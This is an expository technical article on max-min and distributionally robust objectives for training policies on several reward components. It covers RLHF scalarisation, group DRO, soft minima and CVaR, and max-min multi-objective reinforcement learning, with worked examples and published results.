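# Max-min and distributionally robust objectives for training a policy on several rewards

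## Average, worst-case and distributionally robust objectives

Reinforcement learning trains a policy by scoring its actions and making the high-scoring ones more probable. A policy is a rule that assigns a probability to each possible action in a given situation. For a language model, the situation is a prompt and the action is a whole response. Developers often give one response several scores, called reward components, such as one each for helpfulness and safety, or one for every line of a grading rubric. They usually add the components up with fixed weights and train on the total, which is an average objective. With a max-min objective, they instead seek the policy whose lowest reward component is as high as possible. This objective belongs to a wider family from operations research and statistics called distributionally robust optimisation (DRO), in which the decision-maker optimises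 against the worst probability distribution in a stated set instead of relying on a single one.

A response that scores 1.0 for helpfulness and 0.1 for safety has the same average as one that scores 0.55 for both, so training on the average does not favor the second over the first. A worst-case objective does, but it also favors small gains on the worst component even when they require large losses on the better ones. A single component that is hard to satisfy or badly designed can then dominate training.

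### From comparisons to a trained policy

Most of the language-model methods start from reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, lay out the usual pipeline in three steps. Developers first fine-tune a pretrained model on good examples of the task. The result is the reference policy, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. Then people look at two responses to the same prompt and pick the better one, and the developers fit a reward model to those choices: a network that takes a prompt $x$ and a response $y$ and outputs one number, $r(x,y)$. The Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952, links the numbers to the choices:

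$$p(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{\exp r(x,y_1)}{\exp r(x,y_1)+\exp r(x,y_2)} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big),$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function. Equal rewards mean even odds; a lead of 1 means that people pick the better response about 73% of the time, and a lead of 2 about 88%. Fitting consists of minimising $-\log\sigma(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l))$, averaged over the data, with $y_w$ the response that won and $y_l$ the one that lost. Only differences enter the formula, so nothing in it gives two separately fitted reward models a common zero point.

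In the third step the developers train the policy against the reward model:

$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

The second term is the KL penalty. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence is the expected log-ratio between the two policies' probabilities. It is zero when the policies agree and grows as the trained policy puts more probability on responses that the reference policy would rarely produce. The coefficient $\beta$ sets how strongly the objective penalises this divergence. The penalty is included because the learned reward is only a proxy for what people want, and a policy optimised too strongly against it finds bad responses that score well, a failure known as overoptimisation.

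This problem has an exact solution, $\pi^*(y\mid x)\propto\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\exp(r(x,y)/\beta)$. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) rearranges this formula to express the reward in terms of the policy, then fits the policy to the comparisons without a separate reward model. *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* (Ramesh, Hu and colleagues, 2024) builds on this approach for groups of people, in two versions called GR-DPO and GR-IPO.

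For policies that do train against an explicit reward, the long-standing algorithm is Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which samples responses, estimates how much better each one did than expected, and shifts their probabilities accordingly while clipping the updates to keep each step small. The measure of "better than expected" is the advantage. PPO gets its expectation from a second network, often about as large as the policy itself. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which drops that network. For each prompt GRPO samples a group of $G$ responses, scores them $r_1,\dots,r_G$, and sets

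$$\hat A_i=\frac{r_i-\operatorname{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}.$$

Every token of response $i$ then gets the advantage $\hat A_i$. The original GRPO work sampled 64 responses per question and moved the KL penalty from the reward to the loss, with a coefficient of 0.04. The book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that GRPO usually uses far more samples per prompt than PPO because it compares each response only with the other responses to the same prompt. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) still uses this formula, with rewards of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. If one answer in a group of eight were correct, it would get an advantage of about +2.65 and each wrong answer would get about −0.38.

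PPO and GRPO both take one reward value per response, so training on several reward components requires a scalarisation, a rule that combines them into one number.

### The minimum as a choice of weights

Write $v_k(\pi)$ for the expected reward of policy $\pi$ on component $k$, averaged over prompts and over the policy's responses. With $K$ components and weights $w_k$ that the developer fixes beforehand, the average objective is

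$$\max_\pi\;\sum_{k=1}^K w_k\,v_k(\pi)-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}),$$

and the max-min objective is

$$\max_\pi\;\min_{k}\;v_k(\pi)-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

*MPO* (Wang, Gui and colleagues, 2025) compares the two in this form. To illustrate the difference, suppose there is one prompt with two reward components and three possible responses, ignoring the KL penalty for now. Response A scores (1.0, 0.1), B scores (0.1, 1.0) and C scores (0.5, 0.5). With equal weights, A and B average 0.55 each and C averages 0.5. The average objective therefore ranks A and B equally and C last, although C is the only response without a very low score.

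The minimum looks awkward to optimise, because the identity of the lowest component can jump as the policy changes. There is a smoother way of writing it. Let $\Delta_K$ be the simplex, the set of all non-negative weights $\lambda_1,\dots,\lambda_K$ that sum to one. Then

$$\min_k v_k(\pi)=\min_{\lambda\in\Delta_K}\;\sum_{k=1}^K\lambda_k\,v_k(\pi).$$

A weighted average of the rewards is never lower than the smallest reward, and it equals the smallest reward when that reward gets all the weight. The max-min objective is therefore a game between the policy, which maximizes the weighted average, and an imaginary adversary, which chooses the weights to minimize it. The weights that solve the adversary's problem are the worst-case weights.

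The same step turns the problem into DRO. Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, define the field by the problem

$$\inf_{x}\;\sup_{\mathbb{P}\in\mathcal{P}}\;\mathbb{E}_{\mathbb{P}}\big[\ell(x,Z)\big],$$

where $x$ is a decision, $Z$ an uncertain quantity, $\ell$ a loss, and $\mathcal{P}$ the ambiguity set, meaning the family of distributions from which the adversary may choose. Let the decision be the policy, let $Z$ be the index of a component picked at random, and let the loss be $-v_Z(\pi)$. A distribution over $Z$ is then just a vector of weights $\lambda$. If the ambiguity set holds every such distribution, every mixture of the components, the result is the max-min objective; if it holds only the single distribution $w$, the result is the average objective. The KL penalty does not depend on $Z$ and carries over unchanged.

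Ambiguity sets can have many other shapes. Kuhn and colleagues trace the approach to Herbert Scarf's 1958 study of how much stock to order when only the mean and variance of demand are known. His ambiguity set contains every demand distribution with that mean and variance. More recent work often uses a ball around the observed data, which includes every distribution within a given distance, measured by KL divergence or the Wasserstein distance (roughly, how much probability must be moved, and how far, to turn one distribution into the other). At radius zero, the ball contains only the observed distribution, and the robust problem becomes the ordinary one. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) object that a wide ball means training for implausible distributions. They use group DRO, where the adversary can only mix a few known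 groups of data. Because the adversary's problem is linear in the group weights, its optimum again puts all the weight on the worst group.

The literature gives more than one reason to plan for the worst case. Kuhn and colleagues connect DRO to the Ellsberg paradox, in which many people would rather bet on an urn with 50 red and 50 blue balls than on an urn with an unknown mix, even when the odds on the second are no worse. The maxmin expected utility theory of Gilboa and Schmeidler (1989) turns that caution into a decision rule. On this reading, the developer does not know the right weights and guards against a bad guess. Chakraborty and colleagues appeal instead to the egalitarian principle in social choice theory, which puts the worst-off group first even if the weights are known. The mathematics is the same in both cases, but better information about the weights should shrink the ambiguity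 set under the first reason and leave it unchanged under the second.

### How the adversary moves

To solve the game, an algorithm alternates between improving the policy for the current weights and shifting the weights towards whatever the policy does badly. The usual shift is the multiplicative-weights update,

$$\lambda_k\;\leftarrow\;\frac{\lambda_k\exp(-\eta\,v_k(\pi))}{\sum_{j}\lambda_j\exp(-\eta\,v_j(\pi))},$$

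with step size $\eta>0$. A component with low reward gains weight relative to the others, and the division keeps the weights on the simplex. The rule is what comes out of minimising $\eta\sum_k\lambda_k v_k(\pi)$ plus the KL divergence from the old weights to the new ones, so it is a cautious step towards the adversary's best reply. Sagawa and colleagues and Ramesh and colleagues work with losses where this formula has rewards, and there the sign in the exponent flips.

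In the example, start from weights (0.5, 0.5) and suppose that the policy has settled on A. With $\eta=1$ the update gives (0.29, 0.71). Under the new weights A is worth 0.36, C is worth 0.50 and B is worth 0.74, so the policy jumps to B. The next update brings the weights back to (0.5, 0.5), and the cycle can repeat. The mixture of A and B over the rounds solves the max-min problem, with 0.55 on each component, although neither solves it alone. This is why convergence results for such games tend to concern the average of the iterates rather than the last one. For convex losses, Sagawa and colleagues prove a bound on the error of the average iterate that shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{T}$ after $T$ steps, so halving the bound takes four times as many steps. They also found that an earlier algorithm for group DRO, which moved at each iteration to the group with the worst average loss, was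 unstable in some settings.

It is tempting to think that one could find the worst-case weights once and then train on the weighted average. There is something to this. Over policies as probability distributions, the weighted reward is linear in the policy and the KL penalty is convex, so Wang and colleagues can invoke Sion's minimax theorem and swap the order of the two players:

$$\max_\pi\min_{\lambda\in\Delta_K}\;\sum_k\lambda_k v_k(\pi)-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\;=\;\min_{\lambda\in\Delta_K}\max_\pi\;\sum_k\lambda_k v_k(\pi)-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}.$$

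The max-min policy is therefore optimal for some fixed weight vector $\lambda^*$. In the example, $\lambda^*=(0.5,0.5)$. Without a KL penalty, A, B and all their mixtures tie at those weights, so a learner that settles on one response can end with a lowest reward component of 0.1. A KL penalty breaks the tie. With $\beta=0.1$ and a reference policy that is uniform over the three responses, the unique solution puts about 38% on A, 38% on B and 23% on C.

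Neural networks are a harder case because their loss is not convex in the parameters. Sagawa and colleagues construct an example with two data points and one parameter in which the robust solution has a worst loss of 0.6, while every choice of fixed weights gives a worst loss of 1.0.

Their experiments support this. They trained image and text classifiers on data with a misleading shortcut, such as photographs in which waterbirds mostly appear against water. Only 56 of the 4,795 training photographs showed a waterbird on land. Ordinary training reached 97.0% accuracy on average and 63.7% on the worst group, while group DRO reached 93.5% and 91.4%. On MultiNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs that a model has to label as agreeing, neutral or contradictory, group DRO raised worst-group accuracy from 66.4% to 77.7% and lowered average accuracy from 82.8% to 81.4%. Weighting groups in inverse proportion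 to their size gave a worst-group accuracy of 64.8% on MultiNLI, lower than with no reweighting, apparently because it overemphasised the rarest group and reduced accuracy on the others.

Group DRO lost most of its advantage when Sagawa and colleagues let the networks fit the training data perfectly. On a celebrity-face dataset, group DRO and average-loss training both got 41.1% accuracy on the worst group. A model with zero loss on every example is optimal for both the average and the worst case, so the adversary has no higher-loss group to upweight. Only stronger regularisation or early stopping restored the difference. Similarly, the two objectives agree for a policy if some responses get the top score on every reward component and training finds them. They differ when components conflict, as in the example, or when the policy lacks the capacity or training time to satisfy them all.

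### Where the minimum sits

The max-min objective above takes the expectation first and the minimum second. Many systems do it the other way round, scoring every response by its own lowest component and then averaging over responses:

$$\max_\pi\;\min_k\;\mathbb{E}\big[r_k(x,y)\big]\qquad\text{against}\qquad\max_\pi\;\mathbb{E}\big[\min_k r_k(x,y)\big].$$

These are different objectives with different solutions. In the example:

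| Policy | Average | Minimum of the expected rewards | Expected minimum per response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always A | 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Always B | 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Coin flip between A and B | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.10 |
| Always C | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The minimum of the expected rewards is higher for the coin flip, which averages 0.55 on each component. The expected minimum is higher for C, because every response from the coin flip has a component at 0.1. The expected minimum can never exceed the minimum of the expectations, because a response's lowest score is at most its score on any given component, and averaging preserves the inequality. In the game, the adversary for the minimum of expectations commits to one weight vector for all prompts and responses, while the adversary for the expected minimum picks new weights after seeing each response.

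In multi-objective reinforcement learning, an agent receives a vector of rewards. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2021) calls the objective "scalarised expected returns" when the expectation is taken first and "expected scalarised returns" when scalarisation comes first. The order makes no difference for a weighted sum, but it can change the policy under a non-linear rule such as the minimum. *Expected Scalarised Returns Dominance* (2021) gives an example in which the same utility function leads to different choices between lotteries under the two criteria. The guide recommends choosing the order according to how people get value from the policy. A patient undergoes one treatment and lives with that outcome, so scalarisation should come first. If value comes from the average over many runs, the expectation should come first. *Scalarisation-based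 risk concepts for robust multi-objective optimisation* (2024) cites a similar rule from earlier work by Roijers and colleagues, which takes the expectation first when the policy runs many times and its returns accumulate across runs.

A deployed language model fits both descriptions, which may be why published methods use both. It answers many prompts, but a given person reads one answer. The expected minimum seems the better fit for a component like safety, since a harmless answer to one user does not make up for a dangerous answer to another. The argument is less clear for groups of people with opposed tastes. The expected minimum favours responses that nobody objects to much, like C, while the minimum of expectations lets the policy please different groups at different times. Chakraborty et al. and Wang et al. take the minimum over expected rewards. Williams (2024), in *Multi-Objective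 Reinforcement Learning from AI Feedback*, applies the scalarisation inside the expectation, to each response. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) does the same, training on the lowest score from several reward models at every step.

The expected minimum is also convenient because it yields one number per response, so it can go straight into PPO or GRPO with no adversary to maintain. GRPO does add a distortion, because it divides by the group's standard deviation, which removes differences in the size of the reward gap. Suppose a group contains responses A, B and C. Under the average, their rewards are 0.55, 0.55 and 0.50, and their advantages are +0.71, +0.71 and −1.41. Under the minimum, their rewards are 0.1, 0.1 and 0.5, and their advantages are −0.71, −0.71 and +1.41. The signs reverse, as they should, but the sizes are the same, even though the gap between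 the responses is 0.05 under the average and 0.4 under the minimum.

### Between the average and the worst case

Few developers want the pure minimum. Ramesh and colleagues concede that it may be too conservative and damage average performance, and they propose a mixture of the two objectives. In terms of rewards it is

$$(1-\chi)\sum_k w_k v_k(\pi)+\chi\min_k v_k(\pi),$$

where $\chi$ runs from 0 (the average) to 1 (the minimum). They also show what this does to the adversary: its effective weight on component $k$ is $(1-\chi)w_k+\chi\lambda_k$, which can never fall below $(1-\chi)w_k$. With two equally weighted components and $\chi=0.5$, each component keeps at least a quarter of the weight whatever happens. A little worst-case pressure can be enough to change the outcome. If the mixture scores each response separately, C overtakes A and B in the example once $\chi$ exceeds 1/9.

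A soft minimum gets from one end to the other smoothly. The standard form, for a sharpness parameter $\kappa>0$, is

$$m_\kappa(v)=-\frac{1}{\kappa}\log\Big(\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^K\exp(-\kappa v_k)\Big).$$

The soft minimum tends to the plain mean as $\kappa$ approaches zero and to the minimum as $\kappa$ grows. For response A it is 0.45 at $\kappa=1$ and 0.17 at $\kappa=10$. It can also be read as a game in which the adversary may choose any weights but incurs a penalty of $1/\kappa$ times the KL divergence of its weights from equal ones. The worst-case weights have the closed form $\lambda_k\propto\exp(-\kappa v_k)$. Each $\lambda_k$ equals the derivative of the soft minimum with respect to $v_k$, so training on the soft minimum gives every component some weight and the lowest one the most.

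Williams uses another formula under a similar name. It takes weights proportional to $\exp(-r_k/T)$, with a temperature $T$, and reports the weighted mean of the rewards without a KL term. This too runs from the mean (high $T$) to the minimum (low $T$), but unlike the logarithmic form, it can fall when a reward rises. Raising a reward reduces its weight, and once the reward exceeds the weighted mean by more than $T$, raising it further lowers the result. At $T=0.25$, a response with rewards (0.5, 0.1) gets 0.167, while one with (1.0, 0.1) gets only 0.124, even though it is at least as good on both rewards. Williams says a scalarisation should be monotonic in every reward, but this one is monotonic only within a narrow band of scores.

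Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the mean of the worst fraction $q$ of outcomes. With 12 rubric criteria of equal weight and $q=1/4$, it is the mean of the three lowest scores. Setting $q=1$ gives the average, and any $q$ of $1/K$ or less gives the minimum. It can be written as

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_q(v)=\max_b\Big\{b-\frac{1}{qK}\sum_{k=1}^K\max(0,\,b-v_k)\Big\},$$

and in the game it puts a ceiling on the adversary, which may give no component more than $1/(qK)$ of the weight. Kuhn and colleagues place measures of this type in a general result: every coherent risk measure that meets a mild continuity condition is a worst-case expectation over some set of distributions. Sagawa and colleagues give the loss version of the formula for groups and warn that it is hard to train on in small batches, because the cut-off applies to a group's expected loss and a single batch gives a biased estimate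 of the gradient. *Near-Optimal Algorithms for Group Distributionally Robust Optimization and Beyond* (2022) takes the route of the two-player game instead, and its algorithms cover the average of the $k$ highest group losses along with the single highest.

Applied to the scores of response A, (1.0, 0.1), the rules differ as follows:

| Objective | What limits the adversary | Value for A |
|---|---|---|
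| Average | Weights stay at 0.5 each | 0.55 |
| Soft minimum, $\kappa=1$ | A KL charge for uneven weights | 0.45 |
| CVaR, $q=3/4$ | No weight above 2/3 | 0.40 |
| Mixture, $\chi=0.5$ | No weight below 1/4 | 0.33 |
| Minimum | Nothing | 0.10 |

At least one experiment suggests that the choice among these objectives may make little difference after training. Williams trained GPT-2-medium, a small language model, with seven scalarisations, including the average, the minimum, a soft minimum and a lower quantile. With GPT-4-Turbo as the judge, the differences between them were indistinguishable from noise.

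### What the minimum can range over

The index $k$ has stood for a reward component so far, but the same mathematics applies to anything the adversary can choose between. The main candidates are these:

- Objectives. The components are separate aims for one behaviour, such as a wind farm's power output and the wear on its turbines, or the helpfulness and safety of a response.
- People. Each group has its own reward function, and the policy maximises the expected reward of the group it serves worst. Here the scales have to be comparable, since a group whose reward model happens to give low numbers would otherwise always count as the worst off.
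- Groups of training data. The adversary reweights known parts of the dataset, for instance by the country of the people who gave the preferences or by topic, as in the work of Ramesh and colleagues.
- Reward models. Several networks estimate the same true reward and disagree. According to *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, taking the lowest estimate helps prevent overoptimisation as long as at least one network does not overestimate, whereas the mean leaves the policy free to exploit a single faulty network.
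- Plausible reward functions. The set is a region around one learned reward, with no finite list of members. *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (2024) takes this direction to avoid the memory and computing cost of an ensemble. Some methods of this kind replace the lowest reward with the largest regret, the shortfall from the best policy for the same reward function.

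## Max-min reinforcement learning with a vector of rewards

A traffic-light controller that minimises total waiting time can leave the drivers on one road waiting far longer than everyone else. Park, Byeon and colleagues (2024) study problems like this in *The Max-Min Formulation of Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, where the environment returns several rewards at every step and the aim is to maximise the lowest long-run total. In some applications the minimum is the right measure, as with a computing job split across several servers, which finishes only when its slowest part does.

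In state $s$ the policy picks action $a$ with probability $\pi(a\mid s)$. The environment then pays out $K$ rewards $r_1(s,a),\dots,r_K(s,a)$ and moves to state $s'$ with probability $P(s'\mid s,a)$. The return on component $k$ is the expected discounted total

$$J_k(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t r_k(s_t,a_t)\Big],$$

with a discount factor $\gamma<1$, and the problem is $\max_\pi\min_k J_k(\pi)$. The expectation comes first and the minimum second.

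### The linear programme and its dual

When a policy gives a single response, its expected reward is linear in its probabilities. Over a sequence of steps this is no longer true, because changing the action probabilities in one state also changes how often the policy reaches the others. Park and colleagues get the linearity back by changing the variable. Instead of the policy they optimise the occupancy,

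$$d(s,a)=\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\Pr(s_t=s,\,a_t=a),$$

which is the discounted number of times that the policy takes action $a$ in state $s$. Each return is then a plain weighted sum, $J_k=\sum_{s,a}d(s,a)\,r_k(s,a)$. With a variable $c$ standing for the lowest return, the max-min problem becomes a linear programme:

$$\max_{d\ge 0,\;c}\;c\quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_{s,a}d(s,a)\,r_k(s,a)\ge c\;\;\text{for every }k,$$

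$$\sum_{a'}d(s',a')=\mu_0(s')+\gamma\sum_{s,a}P(s'\mid s,a)\,d(s,a)\;\;\text{for every }s'.$$

The last line is a balance condition that requires the visits to each state to equal the starts there, given by the initial distribution $\mu_0$, plus the discounted transitions into that state. Dividing $d(s,a)$ by its sum over all actions in state $s$ recovers the policy from the occupancy.

Every linear programme has a dual, a second programme with the same optimal value, whose variables are prices on the constraints of the first. Here the prices on the $K$ reward constraints turn out to be the worst-case weights $\lambda$, and the prices on the balance conditions are state values $V(s)$:

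$$\min_{\lambda\in\Delta_K,\;V}\;\sum_s\mu_0(s)V(s)\quad\text{subject to}\quad V(s)\ge\sum_k\lambda_k r_k(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)V(s')\;\;\text{for all }s,a.$$

For fixed weights, the smallest $V$ that satisfies these constraints is the optimal value function of an ordinary reinforcement learning problem with reward $\sum_k\lambda_k r_k$. The dual therefore reduces to $\min_\lambda L(\lambda)$, where $L(\lambda)$ is the best achievable return on the weighted reward. Since no policy's lowest return exceeds its weighted return, every $L(\lambda)$ is an upper bound on the max-min value, and the minimisation finds the tightest one.

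Park and colleagues prove that $L$ is convex and piecewise linear. This is because $\sum_k\lambda_k J_k(\pi)$ is linear in $\lambda$ for each deterministic policy $\pi$, and $L$ is the maximum of these linear functions at each point. The search is therefore over $K$ numbers on a convex surface, and standard reinforcement learning can evaluate each point.

### Why the optimal weights are not enough

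The weights alone do not determine the policy, as Park and colleagues show with an example from Roijers and colleagues. The example has one state and three actions. Action $a_1$ gives the reward vector (3, 0), $a_2$ gives (0, 3) and $a_3$ gives (1, 1).

With weight $\lambda_1$ on the first component, the best weighted return is

$$L(\lambda)=\frac{\max\{3\lambda_1,\;3(1-\lambda_1),\;1\}}{1-\gamma},$$

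which is lowest at $\lambda_1=1/2$, where it equals $\frac{3}{2(1-\gamma)}$. This is the correct max-min value. At these weights $a_1$ and $a_2$ are each worth 1.5 per step and $a_3$ is worth 1, so a greedy agent chooses $a_1$ or $a_2$. If it always chooses $a_1$, its returns are $\frac{3}{1-\gamma}$ and 0. The lowest return is 0, worse than the $\frac{1}{1-\gamma}$ that it could have had from always playing $a_3$.

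The solution of the occupancy programme instead splits the visits equally between $a_1$ and $a_2$, so the policy chooses each action with probability $\frac{1}{2}$ at every step, and both returns are $\frac{3}{2(1-\gamma)}$. At equal weights, this policy has the same weighted return as always choosing $a_1$ or always choosing $a_2$. The dual solution gives the weights and the value, but not how to break this tie.

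We should expect ties like this when the components conflict. The slope of $L$ at a given $\lambda$ comes from the returns of the policy that is optimal there. Because $L$ is piecewise linear, its minimum is usually at a kink, where two or more policies with opposite slopes are tied. In the example, always playing $a_1$ favours the first component and always playing $a_2$ favours the second, so only a mixture of the two gives equal returns on both components.

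The policy has to randomise here because it has no memory and there is only one state, so a deterministic policy would repeat the same action forever. A policy that could count steps could instead alternate between $a_1$ and $a_2$, which for $\gamma=0.99$ gives a lowest return of $3\gamma/(1-\gamma^2)$, or 99.5% of the max-min value. But standard algorithms search for memoryless policies, and among those only the coin toss achieves the max-min value.

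### Entropy regularisation

Park and colleagues break the tie by adding a bonus for randomness. Every component receives the extra reward $\alpha\,\mathcal{H}(\pi(\cdot\mid s))$, where $\mathcal{H}$ is the entropy of the action probabilities, which is highest when all actions are equally likely. In the dual, a smooth formula replaces the maximum over actions:

$$V(s)=\alpha\log\sum_a\exp\Big(\frac{1}{\alpha}\Big[\sum_k\lambda_k r_k(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)V(s')\Big]\Big).$$

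The kinks in $L$ disappear, and each weight vector now has exactly one optimal policy,

$$\pi(a\mid s)=\frac{\exp(Q_\lambda(s,a)/\alpha)}{\sum_{a'}\exp(Q_\lambda(s,a')/\alpha)},$$

where $Q_\lambda(s,a)$ is the bracketed quantity above, the weighted value of taking action $a$ and continuing optimally. Solving the dual now gives the policy as well as the value. A KL penalty towards a reference policy, the usual choice for language models, would also work. Park and colleagues prefer entropy because it amounts to a KL penalty towards the uniform policy, which nobody has to train or store.

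In the example, the optimal weights are still equal, and the policy plays $a_1$ and $a_2$ with probability $1/(2+e^{-1/(2\alpha)})$ each. At $\alpha=0.5$, it plays each of them 42% of the time and the inferior $a_3$ 16% of the time, and its lowest return is $\frac{1.42}{1-\gamma}$, compared with an optimum of $\frac{1.50}{1-\gamma}$. At $\alpha=0.1$, the probabilities of $a_1$ and $a_2$ are each within 0.2 percentage points of 50%.

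A small $\alpha$ makes the policy very sensitive to errors in the weights, so the smallest possible $\alpha$ is not necessarily the best choice. Suppose the learned weights are (0.51, 0.49) instead of (0.5, 0.5). At $\alpha=0.1$, the policy then plays $a_1$ 64% of the time and its lowest return drops to $\frac{1.06}{1-\gamma}$, whereas at $\alpha=0.5$ it drops only to $\frac{1.35}{1-\gamma}$.

### The learning algorithm

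The linear programme requires knowledge of $P$ and the reward functions. Park and colleagues also give a model-free algorithm, which learns from sampled experience alone. It uses soft Q-learning, in which a neural network estimates $Q_\lambda(s,a)$ with the entropy bonus included. After a short warm-up with equal weights, it repeats these steps:

1. Act with the current softmax policy and store the experience in a buffer.
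2. Draw 20 slightly different weight vectors, $\lambda+0.01\,u_n$, where each $u_n$ is standard Gaussian noise.
3. Make 20 copies of the Q-network. Give each copy one gradient step of soft Q-learning on its own perturbed weights, with the same batch of experience for all.
4. Use each copy to estimate $L$ at its weights, from the value that it assigns to the initial states.
5. Fit a linear regression from the 20 weight vectors to the 20 estimates. The fitted slope is the estimate of the gradient of $L$.
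6. Delete the copies, move $\lambda$ a small step against the gradient, and project the result back onto the simplex.
7. Train the main Q-network for three gradient steps on the new weights.

The regression replaces the more obvious method of changing one weight at a time, which is sensitive to noise. Park and colleagues prove that the regression slope converges to the gradient of a smoothed version of $L$ as the number of perturbed vectors grows. The optimal value of this smoothed version differs from that of $L$ by an amount proportional to the size of the perturbation. Their proof assumes exact values of $L$ at the perturbed weights, but in practice each copy takes only one gradient step towards those values.

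There is a simpler way to estimate the gradient that they do not use. With the entropy bonus, the derivative of $L$ with respect to $\lambda_k$ equals $J_k$ of the optimal policy for those weights, so an agent that tracks its return on every component already has an estimate of the gradient and needs no copies.

### Minimum and average returns

Park and colleagues compare their algorithm with two others built on deep Q-learning (DQN). One trains on the average of the rewards. The other, Fair Min-DQN, maximises the expected minimum instead of the minimum of the expected returns. There are three environments, and for two of them the published returns are enough to work out the averages:

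| Environment | Method | Returns | Average | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four-Room | Max-min | 0.96, 2.88 | 1.92 | 0.96 |
| Four-Room | Average reward | 0.76, 2.56 | 1.66 | 0.76 |
| Four-Room | Fair Min-DQN | 0.64, 0.60 | 0.62 | 0.60 |
| Species Conservation | Max-min | 27, 38 | 32.5 | 27 |
| Species Conservation | Average reward | 4, 87 | 45.5 | 4 |
| Species Conservation | Fair Min-DQN | 22, 29 | 25.5 | 22 |

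The paper's clearest measurement of the trade-off between the minimum and average rewards comes from Species Conservation, which simulates endangered sea otters and the abalone they eat, with one reward for each population. Training on the average produces a reward of 87 for one population and 4 for the other. The max-min policy raises the minimum from 4 to 27 but lowers the average by 29%.

Four-Room is weaker evidence about the objective. The agent walks through a maze to collect one item of the first type and three of the second. It can collect all four, so the same behaviour is best under both objectives, but the average-reward agent did not reach that optimum. The difference could come from the learning algorithm, since the max-min agent explores by sampling from a softmax and the baselines explore by occasionally acting at random. Park and colleagues explain that Fair Min-DQN did badly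 because it had almost nothing to learn from. If its value estimates start at zero, the minimum stays at zero until the agent has collected both types of item, which rarely happens early in training.

The third environment is the crossroads, where four times as many cars arrive from the north and south as from the east and west. Every 30 simulated seconds, the controller chooses one of four light phases. Each road's reward is proportional to the negative of its waiting time. The lowest return among the four roads was −1,455 for max-min, −1,837 for Fair Min-DQN and −2,397 for the average reward. The max-min algorithm learned weights of 0.43 for north, 0.30 for south, 0.15 for east and 0.12 for west. When Park and colleagues switched off only the weight learning, the gap between the busy and quiet roads widened again. This is better evidence that the weights help than the comparison with DQN.

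They plot the four returns without printing their values, but give the standard deviation across the roads, which is 175 for max-min and 937 for the average reward. Combined with the minimum returns, these put the average return between about −1,370 and −1,150 for max-min, and between about −1,930 and −770 for the average-reward controller. The ranges overlap, so the printed figures don't show whether max-min lowered the average return.

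### A faster adversary

In Byeon, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning with Max-Min Criterion*, an overlapping team drops the perturbed copies and treats the problem directly as a game between a learner and an adversary. The learner improves its policy on the current weighted reward with PPO. The adversary updates the weights from the returns that it observes:

$$\lambda_k\;\leftarrow\;\frac{\big(\lambda_k\,e^{-\eta J_k(\pi)}\big)^{b}}{\sum_j\big(\lambda_j\,e^{-\eta J_j(\pi)}\big)^{b}},\qquad b=\frac{1}{1+\eta\tau}.$$

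Here $\eta$ is the step size and $\tau$ scales an entropy bonus for the adversary. With $\tau=0$ this is the ordinary multiplicative-weights update. A positive $\tau$ makes the exponent $b$ smaller than one, which pulls the weights towards equality at every step. The weights stop changing only when $\lambda_k\propto\exp(-J_k/\tau)$. These are the worst-case weights of the soft minimum with sharpness $1/\tau$, so the algorithm optimises a soft minimum of the returns.

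They call this algorithm ERAM. A variant, ARAM, pulls the weights towards a moving target instead of equality. The target favours components related to the currently worst one, as measured by the average product of their rewards. The lowest returns were:

| Environment | ARAM | ERAM | Park and colleagues | GGF-PPO | GGF-DQN | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic, 4 roads | −1,160 | −1,387 | −1,681 | −1,731 | −1,838 | −2,774 |
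| Traffic, 4 roads, asymmetric | −2,696 | −2,732 | −3,510 | −3,501 | −3,053 | −4,245 |
| Traffic, 16 lanes | −15,043 | −17,334 | −23,663 | −21,663 | −17,792 | −27,499 |
| Species Conservation | 31 | 27 | 27 | 27 | 22 | 4 |
| Robot arm, 4 targets | 25.27 | 25.13 | 23.54 | 24.32 | 23.90 | 22.44 |
| Four-Room, larger item set | 1.80 | 1.56 | 1.02 | 1.47 | 0.02 | 0.12 |

GGF-DQN maximises the expected minimum. GGF-PPO puts all the weight on whichever component is currently worst, much like the early group-DRO rule that Sagawa and colleagues found unstable. GGF-PPO is the fairest comparison for ERAM and ARAM because all three use PPO. In the table, ARAM beats it in every environment, and ERAM beats it in all but Species Conservation, where they tie. The 2024 algorithm does worse than both GGF methods on the two harder traffic problems, even though it targets the exact max-min objective and GGF-DQN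 does not.

On the four-road problem, the 2024 algorithm scores −1,681 in Byeon and colleagues' paper, against −1,455 in the original paper by Park and colleagues. The two papers compute the score differently. Park and colleagues averaged each road's return over five training runs and then took the minimum, while Byeon and colleagues took the minimum within each run and then averaged. Averaging first can make the results look balanced when one run neglects the north road and another neglects the east, even though neither run's policy is balanced.

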